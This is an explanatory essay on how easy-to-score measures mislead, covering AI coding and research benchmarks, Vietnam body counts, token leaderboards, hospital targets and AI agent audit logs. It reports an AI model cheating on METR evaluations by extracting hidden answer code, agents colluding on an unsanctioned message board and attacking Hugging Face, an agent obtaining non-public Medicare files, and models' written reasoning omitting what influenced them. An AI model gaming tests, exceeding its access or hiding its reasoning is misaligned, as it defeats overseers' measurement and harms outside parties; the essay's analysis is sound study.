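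The theorems on incomplete objectives show how a system that optimises a few attributes can deplete the others, but they don't explain why institutions would let this continue. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses five possible reasons. An organisation that refuses to use such systems may fall behind its competitors. People who profit from them will lobby against regulation. Others will honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since many of the figures will be improving. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems may resist being changed.

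Clarke's example of the first reason is American police departments that use cheap prediction software despite its bias against people of colour, because they have little money and must meet crime targets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people might still prefer the software on reflection if the alternative was more crime, higher costs and the bias of human officers. Clarke accepted the point but added that using the software now could make it harder to abandon later, when such systems are more powerful.

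### Three objections

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post, makes three objections. The first, drawn from history, is that people usually try a new method on everything and stop where it doesn't solve their problem. In the late 1940s, for example, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

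The second objection is that machine learning was already in wide use by 2019, but the critic saw no sign of the predicted drift. Third, the critic questioned why measurability deserves special attention, since machine learning also needed large datasets and was poor at working out causes, and one could imagine a similar disaster for each weakness.

In reply to the first objection, readers said that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas an AI system that acts on its own may do damage before anyone notices. One reader also thought the argument applied only once AI was responsible for most of the economy, a situation that has no precedent. In reply to the second, readers pointed to social media feeds that maximise clicks and to classifiers whose fairness nobody can measure. The reply to the third was that progress would probably remove the other weaknesses,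 but the difficulty of specifying what people want was the most likely to remain.

These replies don't fit together well. If the argument applies only to an economy run by AI, then the faults of today's social media feeds are weak evidence for it and don't show that the gap is growing. The reply about Dantzig is stronger, because companies now let AI systems act with little supervision. Another objection, to the second premise, is that people could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. That premise is the easiest of the three to test now, by comparing how well AI systems do on work that software scores and on work that people judge.

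### Code that passes its tests

Researchers mostly test AI on what is easy to score. Of the 210 safety tests that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of yes-or-no outcomes, such as "harmful" or "harmless", and only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 well-known projects that tested or demonstrated AI doing AI research. In 12 of them, a program or another model did the scoring. Developers also train AI on tasks that are easy to score, because a program can score millions of attempts that nobody has time to read. Outsiders can't see how much of the training uses such tasks.

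SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding tests, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, would accept such patches. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

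Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

The table compares the two scores. The last column shows how many more points a year the automatic score gained than the maintainers' score, with the standard error in brackets.

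| Patches compared | Average gap (points) | Extra yearly gain of the automatic score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Four models that led the field when released | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| One project, Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| One project, scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |

The gap appears in every row, but the evidence that it is widening is weak. Among the four leading models, the difference in growth could easily be due to chance, and in scikit-learn, the maintainers' score rose faster than the automatic one.

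A gap measured in percentage points can also widen without any change in the quality of the passing patches. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. When 40% pass, maintainers accept 20% of all patches, a gap of 20 points. When 80% pass, they accept 40%, a gap of 40 points. The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is therefore a better guide to whether models are learning to pass tests at the expense of other qualities.

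METR's breakdown of rejections contains evidence against such a trade-off. Most of the progress from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to its Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the automated tests don't score. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems. All five models are now at least a year old.

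### Research that no program can score

Kirgis and colleagues chose work that has no automatic test. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and use the internet by itself, worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 to run the model and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

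Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, handled the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to fix only one software bug for them. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

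In fifteen rounds of review, a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

The AI reviews matter for Christiano's second premise. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers can train models on their verdicts, and research becomes another task that is easy to score. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this. Both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer may have rejected them because it recognised bad work or because it rejects everything.

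There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. By their own account, some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to produce a paper, so they couldn't report finding nothing worth publishing. Many of the same failures appeared when the team repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's strongest model wasn't available.

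The study also gives some evidence of progress on work that people judge. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the same model wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors. With more reasoning, it reviewed the literature better and wrote more clearly, but it was no better at judging which ideas to pursue.

When AI-written papers pass peer review, this is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. One passed review for a 2025 workshop, and the company Intology reported that a major language-technology conference accepted another that year, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.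 If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as a sign of progress. Kirgis and colleagues note that another language model judged those sessions, so the success rate is also an automatic score.

### Three scores for one model

Even when scoring is automated, people have to decide what counts as success. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

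In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

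| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

The estimates differ so much because each comes from a curve fitted to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Suppose a model completes 60% of four-hour tasks and 45% of sixteen-hour tasks. A standard curve through these two points crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If a few disputed attempts raise the sixteen-hour rate to 55%, the curve is flatter and crosses 50% at about 62 hours. Excluding the disputed attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

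METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its usual method gives 11.3 hours, about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

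The cheating fits Christiano's first premise, since the model found ways to raise its score that the testers had not intended. It also makes progress harder to track, because if the next model is caught cheating less often, it may be more honest or better at avoiding detection. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct.

### Tests that reject correct code

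The METR reviewers found patches that passed the tests and shouldn't have, but tests can also reject correct solutions. In a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can raise scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

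OpenAI later found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and traces them to the way programmers work. Programmers on a project often discuss a problem at length before agreeing on a change, then write tests for that particular change. For example, a user might ask for an error message when a date is invalid, and the project's test might check for the exact words the programmer chose. A model given only the request can write a good message and still fail the test.

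METR had found far fewer cases of tests rejecting valid patches. When its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, concentrating on problems that models often failed. METR looked at patches that particular models had written, which may have been wrong even if the tests were unfair.

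Faulty tests can also distort a trend. As models approach the highest score the tests allow, the automatic score levels off even if the models continue to improve. If maintainers meanwhile accept more and more patches, the gap appears to close, even though the models' improvement hasn't shifted from passing tests to writing better code. OpenAI says flaws in tests have become easier to detect, so some of these errors may be temporary.

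### Errors that build up

Some newer tests use software at every stage. One model writes the tasks, another plays the customer whom the AI agent has to help, and a program or a third model judges the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a simple way to think about how errors build up across the stages. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity that remains after task writing, simulation and judging, each between 0 and 1, then

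V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Three successive stages that lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their input leave 42% of the original (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), although none of these losses looks disastrous by itself.

Caban collects examples of each kind of loss. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark. In another study, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A judging program that searches for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France would reliably accept the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

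The formula is a rule of thumb, as Caban acknowledges, and it assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 30 are badly written, 20 have an unrealistic customer and 25 get the wrong verdict. If the errors are independent, about 42 tasks are free of all three. If the errors all fall within the same 30 tasks, 70 are sound, so the product is not a strict upper limit. If the errors never overlap, only 25 tasks are sound. Caban is most concerned about tests in which one company's models do all three jobs, because blind spots they share may not show up when researchers check each stage.

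Researchers often don't collect the information needed to estimate the losses. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and related topics, and 26 reported no measure of agreement between judges that corrected for chance. This correction matters because two judges who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so 85% agreement is hardly better than guessing. The papers were not a random sample, and five involved no rating, so the share in the whole field may differ.

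A longer chain of automatic stages can make a score a less accurate measure of the work it stands for, even if the models being tested haven't changed.

### A widening gap or a lag in measurement?

The results so far show a gap between automatic scores and human judgement. This could be because models are falling further behind on work that is hard to measure, or because evidence of their improvement there arrives late, since human review is slow and the existing tests are out of date.

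One way to tell these apart is to measure how long after the automatic score the maintainers' score reaches the same level. Suppose the maintainers' score reaches 40% a year after the automatic score does, and later reaches 60% a year after it too. Human-judged quality is then behind by a constant amount of time. If the delay instead grows from one year at 40% to three years at 60%, the gap is widening. Comparing dates avoids the difficulty with points, since two scores that rise at different speeds can still be compared at the same level.

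This requires the same reviewers to judge patches from old and new models together, without knowing which is which. METR warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code, and comparing reviews from different years would mix that shift with changes in the models. Including human-written patches, as METR did, would help detect a shift in standards.

Developers could also repair the faulty tests and let models revise their work after comments. If most of the gap disappears, the cause was poor testing or the lack of a second attempt. If it remains, the models lack something that the tests don't measure.

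Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. The second premise becomes less plausible if reviewers' scores for the agents' research rise quickly on new unpublished questions, and more plausible if agents keep getting better at engineering but still receive scores of 1 and 2.

Neither result would prove that measurability is the cause, because work that is hard to score is often hard in other ways. The original research took months, and an agent might fail at a task of that length even if it were easy to score. A fairer comparison would match tasks by how long they take skilled people, then test whether models improve more slowly on the ones that only people can judge.

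The most direct test would be for a developer to take two copies of a model, give one extra training on tasks that a program can score, and have people judge both copies on work that no program can score. If the extra training improved both kinds of work by similar amounts, the skills would carry over and the second premise would be much weaker. If it improved only the scored tasks, or made the other work worse, the result would provide the evidence that Christiano's argument now lacks.

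## How do usage counts and dashboards change what organisations attend to?

How easily work can be measured also affects how organisations judge their staff. Few managers can inspect everyone's work, so many rely on a dashboard, a screen that shows a few automatically updated counts. Counting logins, messages or documents with software takes almost no effort, but somebody has to investigate to learn what that activity achieved.

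In a 1971 speech to marketing executives, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described how an organisation can go wrong in four steps. It begins by measuring whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it goes. Then it ignores the rest, or gives it an arbitrary number. Next it presumes that whatever is hard to measure can't be very important, and finally it says that such things don't exist. He called this the McNamara fallacy, after the US Secretary of Defense who had tried to manage the Vietnam War through statistics.

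### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1962 Robert McNamara was reportedly listing measures of the Vietnam War when Edward Lansdale, an air force general, told him he had left out an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was, then rubbed it out when Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese.

The Vietnam War had no front line, so the Americans had reason to track it with numbers. According to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a history of the war's statistics, they could count their own efforts most accurately, such as the goods they had supplied, but these counts didn't measure whether the South Vietnamese government was gaining ground. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols responded by going where boats were crowded together and quick to search, instead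 of where they were more likely to find the enemy.

The best-known count was of enemy dead in the Vietnam War. The American command hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and officers who reported few bodies hurt their chances of promotion. Some officers counted dead civilians as soldiers, and others invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled that when he told callers on the radio he didn't know his body count, they told him to "make one up". Jones (2026) describes a 1974 survey of 173 generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam. Of the 64% who replied, 61% said the counts were "often inflated".

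The total may still have been roughly right. Bombs and artillery killed many soldiers whose bodies nobody could count, and *The War in Numbers* judges that these deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, puts the error in the overall figure at no more than 15 or 20%. But even if errors cancel out in the total, each unit's count can still be wrong. Suppose one battalion kills 100 soldiers and reports the 60 bodies it can find, while another kills 40 and reports 80. The total of 140 is correct, but a general who uses the reports to decide whom to promote will choose the commander whose battalion killed fewer soldiers.

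Officers usually held a field command for only six or twelve months. Askonas argues that this was too short to show results from winning over villages, so the body count was the one figure they could reliably raise. During one operation, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, or about 15 bodies per weapon. American figures for captured weapons were generally more reliable than those for enemy losses, so the mismatch suggests that many of the reported dead weren't fighters or didn't exist. Officials working with the villages complained that the division had undone years of their work, but its commander later received a higher command.

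The estimates of enemy strength closely parallel Yankelovich's fourth step. By 1967 American analysts knew they had been undercounting guerrillas and militia members. The two most senior generals in Vietnam feared how the press would react to a higher total and suggested leaving out the militias. The official total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October, even though the estimates for guerrillas and support troops had risen. At the end of January 1968 the enemy launched the Tet Offensive, its largest attack until then. At the time, the command put the number of North Vietnamese regular troops in the South at 55,744, which it later revised to 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that commanders might have taken warnings of the attack more seriously if they had acknowledged the build-up.

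Yankelovich's account of McNamara omits that he resisted unwelcome numbers as well as unmeasured feelings. In October 1963, State Department analysts used the kind of statistics he trusted to show that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked for an assurance that they wouldn't do it again. Askonas counts more than 180 measures available to the command, and says that nobody knew how to make sense of them without a clearer strategy. Even a perfect body count would not have shown how many losses the enemy was prepared to take, which the Americans badly underestimated.

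### Counting tokens

AI suppliers set limits and prices in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word, so an employer can often see how many each employee uses. In the first half of 2026, some technology companies treated high token use as a sign of a good employee, and trying to use as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing".

The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*, citing the technology publication The Information, says that an employee at Meta, rather than management, built an internal leaderboard on which heavy AI users could earn titles such as "Cache Wizard". That leaderboard has since come down. A New York Times column reprinted in the Deccan Herald, citing two unnamed people, describes leaderboards at Meta and OpenAI. It also reports that managers at Meta and Shopify, an online-shopping company, had started to consider AI use in performance reviews. Shopify replied that token use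 was only one of its measures and that it also looked at how AI "improves and amplifies" work. Meta and OpenAI declined to comment.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* summarises a Financial Times report that staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, to run unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. The evidence comes from anonymous employees, and neither account estimates how many people did this or what share of the total tokens they added.

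Amazon's official position was that the counts played no part in performance reviews, but one of the anonymous employees said, "Managers are looking at it." Both statements could be true, since a manager can form an opinion of someone from a leaderboard without mentioning it in a review. An employee who suspects this has a reason to raise her count regardless of the policy.

Amazon's two measures also differ in how much people can inflate them. One trivial question a week is enough for a developer to count towards the 80% target, and further use adds nothing. A token total has no upper limit. One start-up founder told the New York Times columnist that a single agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week. The columnist had used only a few million during a period of coding with AI for four or five hours a day.

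Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that something was wrong if an engineer who cost $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so he has a financial interest in their use. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, made a better case for leaderboards. He called them a very cheap way to learn about new ways of working, and said that older measures such as lines of code had faults too. When nobody yet knows what a tool is good for, its heaviest users are sensible people to ask. This argument supports using a leaderboard to find those people, but not rewarding them for their rank. Orosz also wrote that avoiding AI was becoming a career risk at large technology companies "regardless of output quality".

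The fashion for maximising AI use passed quickly. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-June Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting how much AI their employees used. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes a consultant at Bain whose large clients had seen their token costs double almost every other month. Spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers comes to $4 million a month, a bill that she said no manager has planned for.

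The bill, which is as easy to measure as the tokens, seems to have changed the companies' minds. They had treated the token count first as an achievement and then as an expense, but neither view depends on what the tokens produced. A cap on use restricts an agent that fixes a serious fault as much as one that writes an email nobody needs.

### Following the work past the first count

Two studies from 2026 followed software development through several stages, so they can show how much a manager's conclusions depend on which stage they look at. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone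 merges it. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| What the manager counts | Change | What it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending per developer each month (July 2025 to April 2026) | $42 to $856 | Staff have embraced AI, or costs are out of control |
| Pull requests per active developer each month (early 2025 to April 2026) | 21.2 to 44.3 (2.09 times) | AI has doubled productivity |
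| Share of pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% to 68% | The company is losing control of its code |
| Share of pull requests that undo an earlier change | Slightly down | Quality has not suffered |

A token leaderboard would have shown the roughly twentyfold rise in the first row. Over the same ten months, pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

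The doubling of pull requests is better evidence of real work than one might expect when the target was publicly announced. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

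AI's share of the doubling is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave smaller estimates, neither clearly distinguishable from zero by the usual 5% standard. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, so other firms would probably see a smaller increase.

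The target did not cover review. The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, and automated review made up much of the difference. Based on the table's figures, the number of pull requests per developer that nobody reviewed rose from about 2 a month to 14. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%, but because there were more pull requests, the number rose slightly, from about eight per developer to nine. People were carefully reviewing about as much code as before, but that code had become a much smaller share of what the company shipped.

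The last row of the table is only partly reassuring, because developers undo a change when somebody notices that it is faulty, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues take the figure as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that it does not capture defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work from lines of code to published releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of related changes developers save as they work, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the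 numbered versions they publish, rose by 30%.

A manager who counted lines of code would conclude that one developer could now do the work of seventeen, while one who counted releases would see a gain of less than a third. The two counts don't cover quite the same tools because, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, agents that work alone can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%, far more than releases did.

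Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, output at each stage depends on what the AI-assisted stage before it supplies, A, and on human effort, H. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, a simple version of the model is

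output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the power of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%, because people would still have to do their part. The equal weights are for illustration, but they show how a huge rise in one count can be compatible with a modest gain in the finished product.

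The researchers then looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't cover software that companies write for themselves. A team that continuously updates one internal program might do valuable work without adding to either releases or downloads.

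### Waiting times in English hospitals

A target can also produce much of the intended improvement. In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for England's public hospitals, published a rating for each hospital, and threatened to dismiss the managers of the worst. Emergency departments were to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours, and ambulance services were to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes.

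Reported waits fell sharply, but *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) presents evidence that hospitals and ambulance services had gamed some of the figures. Some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others brought in extra staff while the government was measuring performance. Some ambulance services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under eight minutes and few just over. Bevan and Hood argued that, without better independent checks, nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

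*Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2008) compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same targets regime. Long waits became less common in England relative to Scotland whichever data were used, though the size of the difference varied. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye found that the four-hour limit in England's emergency departments shortened waits and led doctors to admit more patients to hospital, some of whom might otherwise have gone home. They also estimated that fewer patients died, more likely because of the shorter waits than the extra admissions.

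Neither study disproves the gaming, because a hospital could hold some patients in ambulances and still treat most people sooner. Deaths are useful evidence because the target didn't reward hospitals for reducing them, and a hospital can't easily lower them by changing when it starts timing a patient's wait.

### Why some counts held up better

Reducing hospital waits was worthwhile in itself, even though the recorded times could mislead, but few people want tokens for their own sake. The further a count is from the result that matters, the more ways there are to raise it without improving the result. It also matters how easy the count is to inflate. An Amazon employee could add millions of tokens by leaving an agent running, whereas a developer who wanted to pad the count of merged pull requests had to get each change into code that colleagues also used. Padding that count becomes easier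 as companies hand review to software.

In Vietnam, the officers who reported body counts had careers that depended on those numbers. Many reports of hospital waits also came from people whose careers depended on them. People who compared the body counts with the number of weapons captured could see a problem, but the command did little about it. An independent record helps only if someone with authority is willing to act when it differs from the reported figures.

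A count can also mislead because of the cases it omits. From 1967 the Americans graded South Vietnam's hamlets by how firmly the government controlled them. A hamlet under complete enemy control had no government administration, so the government might not list it. If the government controlled 600 of 1,000 hamlets and 100 of the others dropped off the list, its share would rise from 60% to 67% without it gaining any. Similarly, the four-hour figures for English hospitals omitted patients waiting in ambulances outside. Keeping them there would not have improved the figures if the clock had started when the ambulance arrived.

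## What do the logs of AI agents record, and what do investigators find missing?

Managers can easily count the tasks that an AI agent completes. But if an agent does something harmful with a tool such as a web browser or a payments system, an investigator has to find out what it did, what it had seen, who had allowed the action and what happened afterwards. Agents often act on other people's computers, so several organisations may each hold part of the evidence.

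### The log of one refund

Suppose the online shop turns its support assistant into an agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that the shop has charged her $240 twice. The agent finds both charges on the order page. It can refund at most $100 by itself, so it asks an employee to approve the refund. The employee approves, and the payments system accepts the request. But the customer had also complained to her bank, which had reversed the second charge the day before, so she gets the money back twice.

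A full log of this refund would include the following fields, most of which TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* also recommends to heads of security.

| Field | Entry for this refund | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop's refund rules and the customer's request | What the shop and the customer wanted |
| Assembled context | Her messages, the order page with two charges, that day's refund policy | What the agent had seen |
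| Model version and settings | Version number, active filters | Which system acted |
| Tool calls and results | Refund of $240 requested at 10:42, reply "accepted" | What happened |
| Permissions | Up to $100 without approval | What the agent could do alone |
| Approval | The employee's name, the time, the summary on her screen | Who authorised the refund, and on what information |
| Outside effects | $240 paid to her card, $240 already returned by the bank | What followed |

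The shop's software can fill in the first six fields at the time of the refund. The last field depends on the payments system and the bank, whose records may arrive days later. Unless someone links those records to the agent's log, the refund looks successful because it is marked "accepted", even though that means only that the payments system took the request.

At each step, software assembles the model's context, the text it will read, from instructions, messages, documents and the results of earlier tool calls. If the log stores only a link to the refund policy and someone later edits the policy, the investigator will read a version the agent never saw. Agarwal and colleagues found the same fault in systems that logged a reference to a user's profile.

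An agent's context can also include messages from other agents. METR and Redwood Research found that during a test in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece on the evidence companies should keep about their agents cites this finding. An investigator who had a complete list of one agent's actions, but none of the messages it had read, could easily misjudge why it acted.

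The piece also recommends logging the permissions in force when the agent acts, because they may have changed since the company installed it. Separate software, rather than the model, should decide whether to allow an action and record that decision. Otherwise the only evidence that the agent had permission might be its own statement.

### Actions and decisions

A company can record every action correctly and still be unable to explain a decision. A TechTarget article about AI in business software distinguishes audit trails from decision trails. An audit trail records what happened, when, who or what did it, and whether someone approved it. A decision trail also records the evidence available, how the AI interpreted it, what the human reviewer saw, and what the reviewer accepted or changed.

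The shop's audit trail would show that the agent requested a refund, an employee approved it and the payment succeeded, with no sign of an error. The decision trail would show that the employee saw only one line, "duplicate charge confirmed, refund $240", and no information from the bank. The shop could then add bank reversals to the order page. With only the audit trail, the shop might have blamed the employee or retrained the model, and neither would have prevented the next double refund.

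In the article's main example, an AI tool interviews a job candidate and writes a summary, which a recruiter uses to decide whether to continue with the candidate. If the employer keeps only the recruiter's decision, nobody can later check whether the summary left out a relevant qualification. The recruiter is in much the same position as the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' theory, who rate a system by a partial record of its work.

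Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies can log this text too. It often helps investigators. For example, it might show that the agent considered a bank reversal and assumed there was none. But the text is not a full account of the model's computation. A model produces each word through a vast number of arithmetic operations, and the text may not mention everything that influenced the result.

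In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may mention hints more often, but an investigator can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

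An investigator can test an agent's explanation for an action if the log includes the full context and the model version. If the agent wrote that it requested a refund because the order page showed two charges, she can run the same version many times with one charge removed from the page. If it still requests the refund nearly as often, the stated reason is probably not the main one. She can't rerun the case if the log lacks the context, and she may be testing a different model if it lacks the version.

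### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. Both OpenAI and the Australian government say they have no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

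The timeline below draws mainly on documents that the government later tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises them. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early 19 June in eastern Australia) | The agent obtains the files | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 32 |
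| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare access | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
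| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 98 |

OpenAI evidently had a record of the access before August, because its team found the access by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the company began this review partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The first 55 days of delay therefore happened because nobody noticed what was already in the log. Without the more conspicuous attack on Hugging Face, the search might have started later or not at all.

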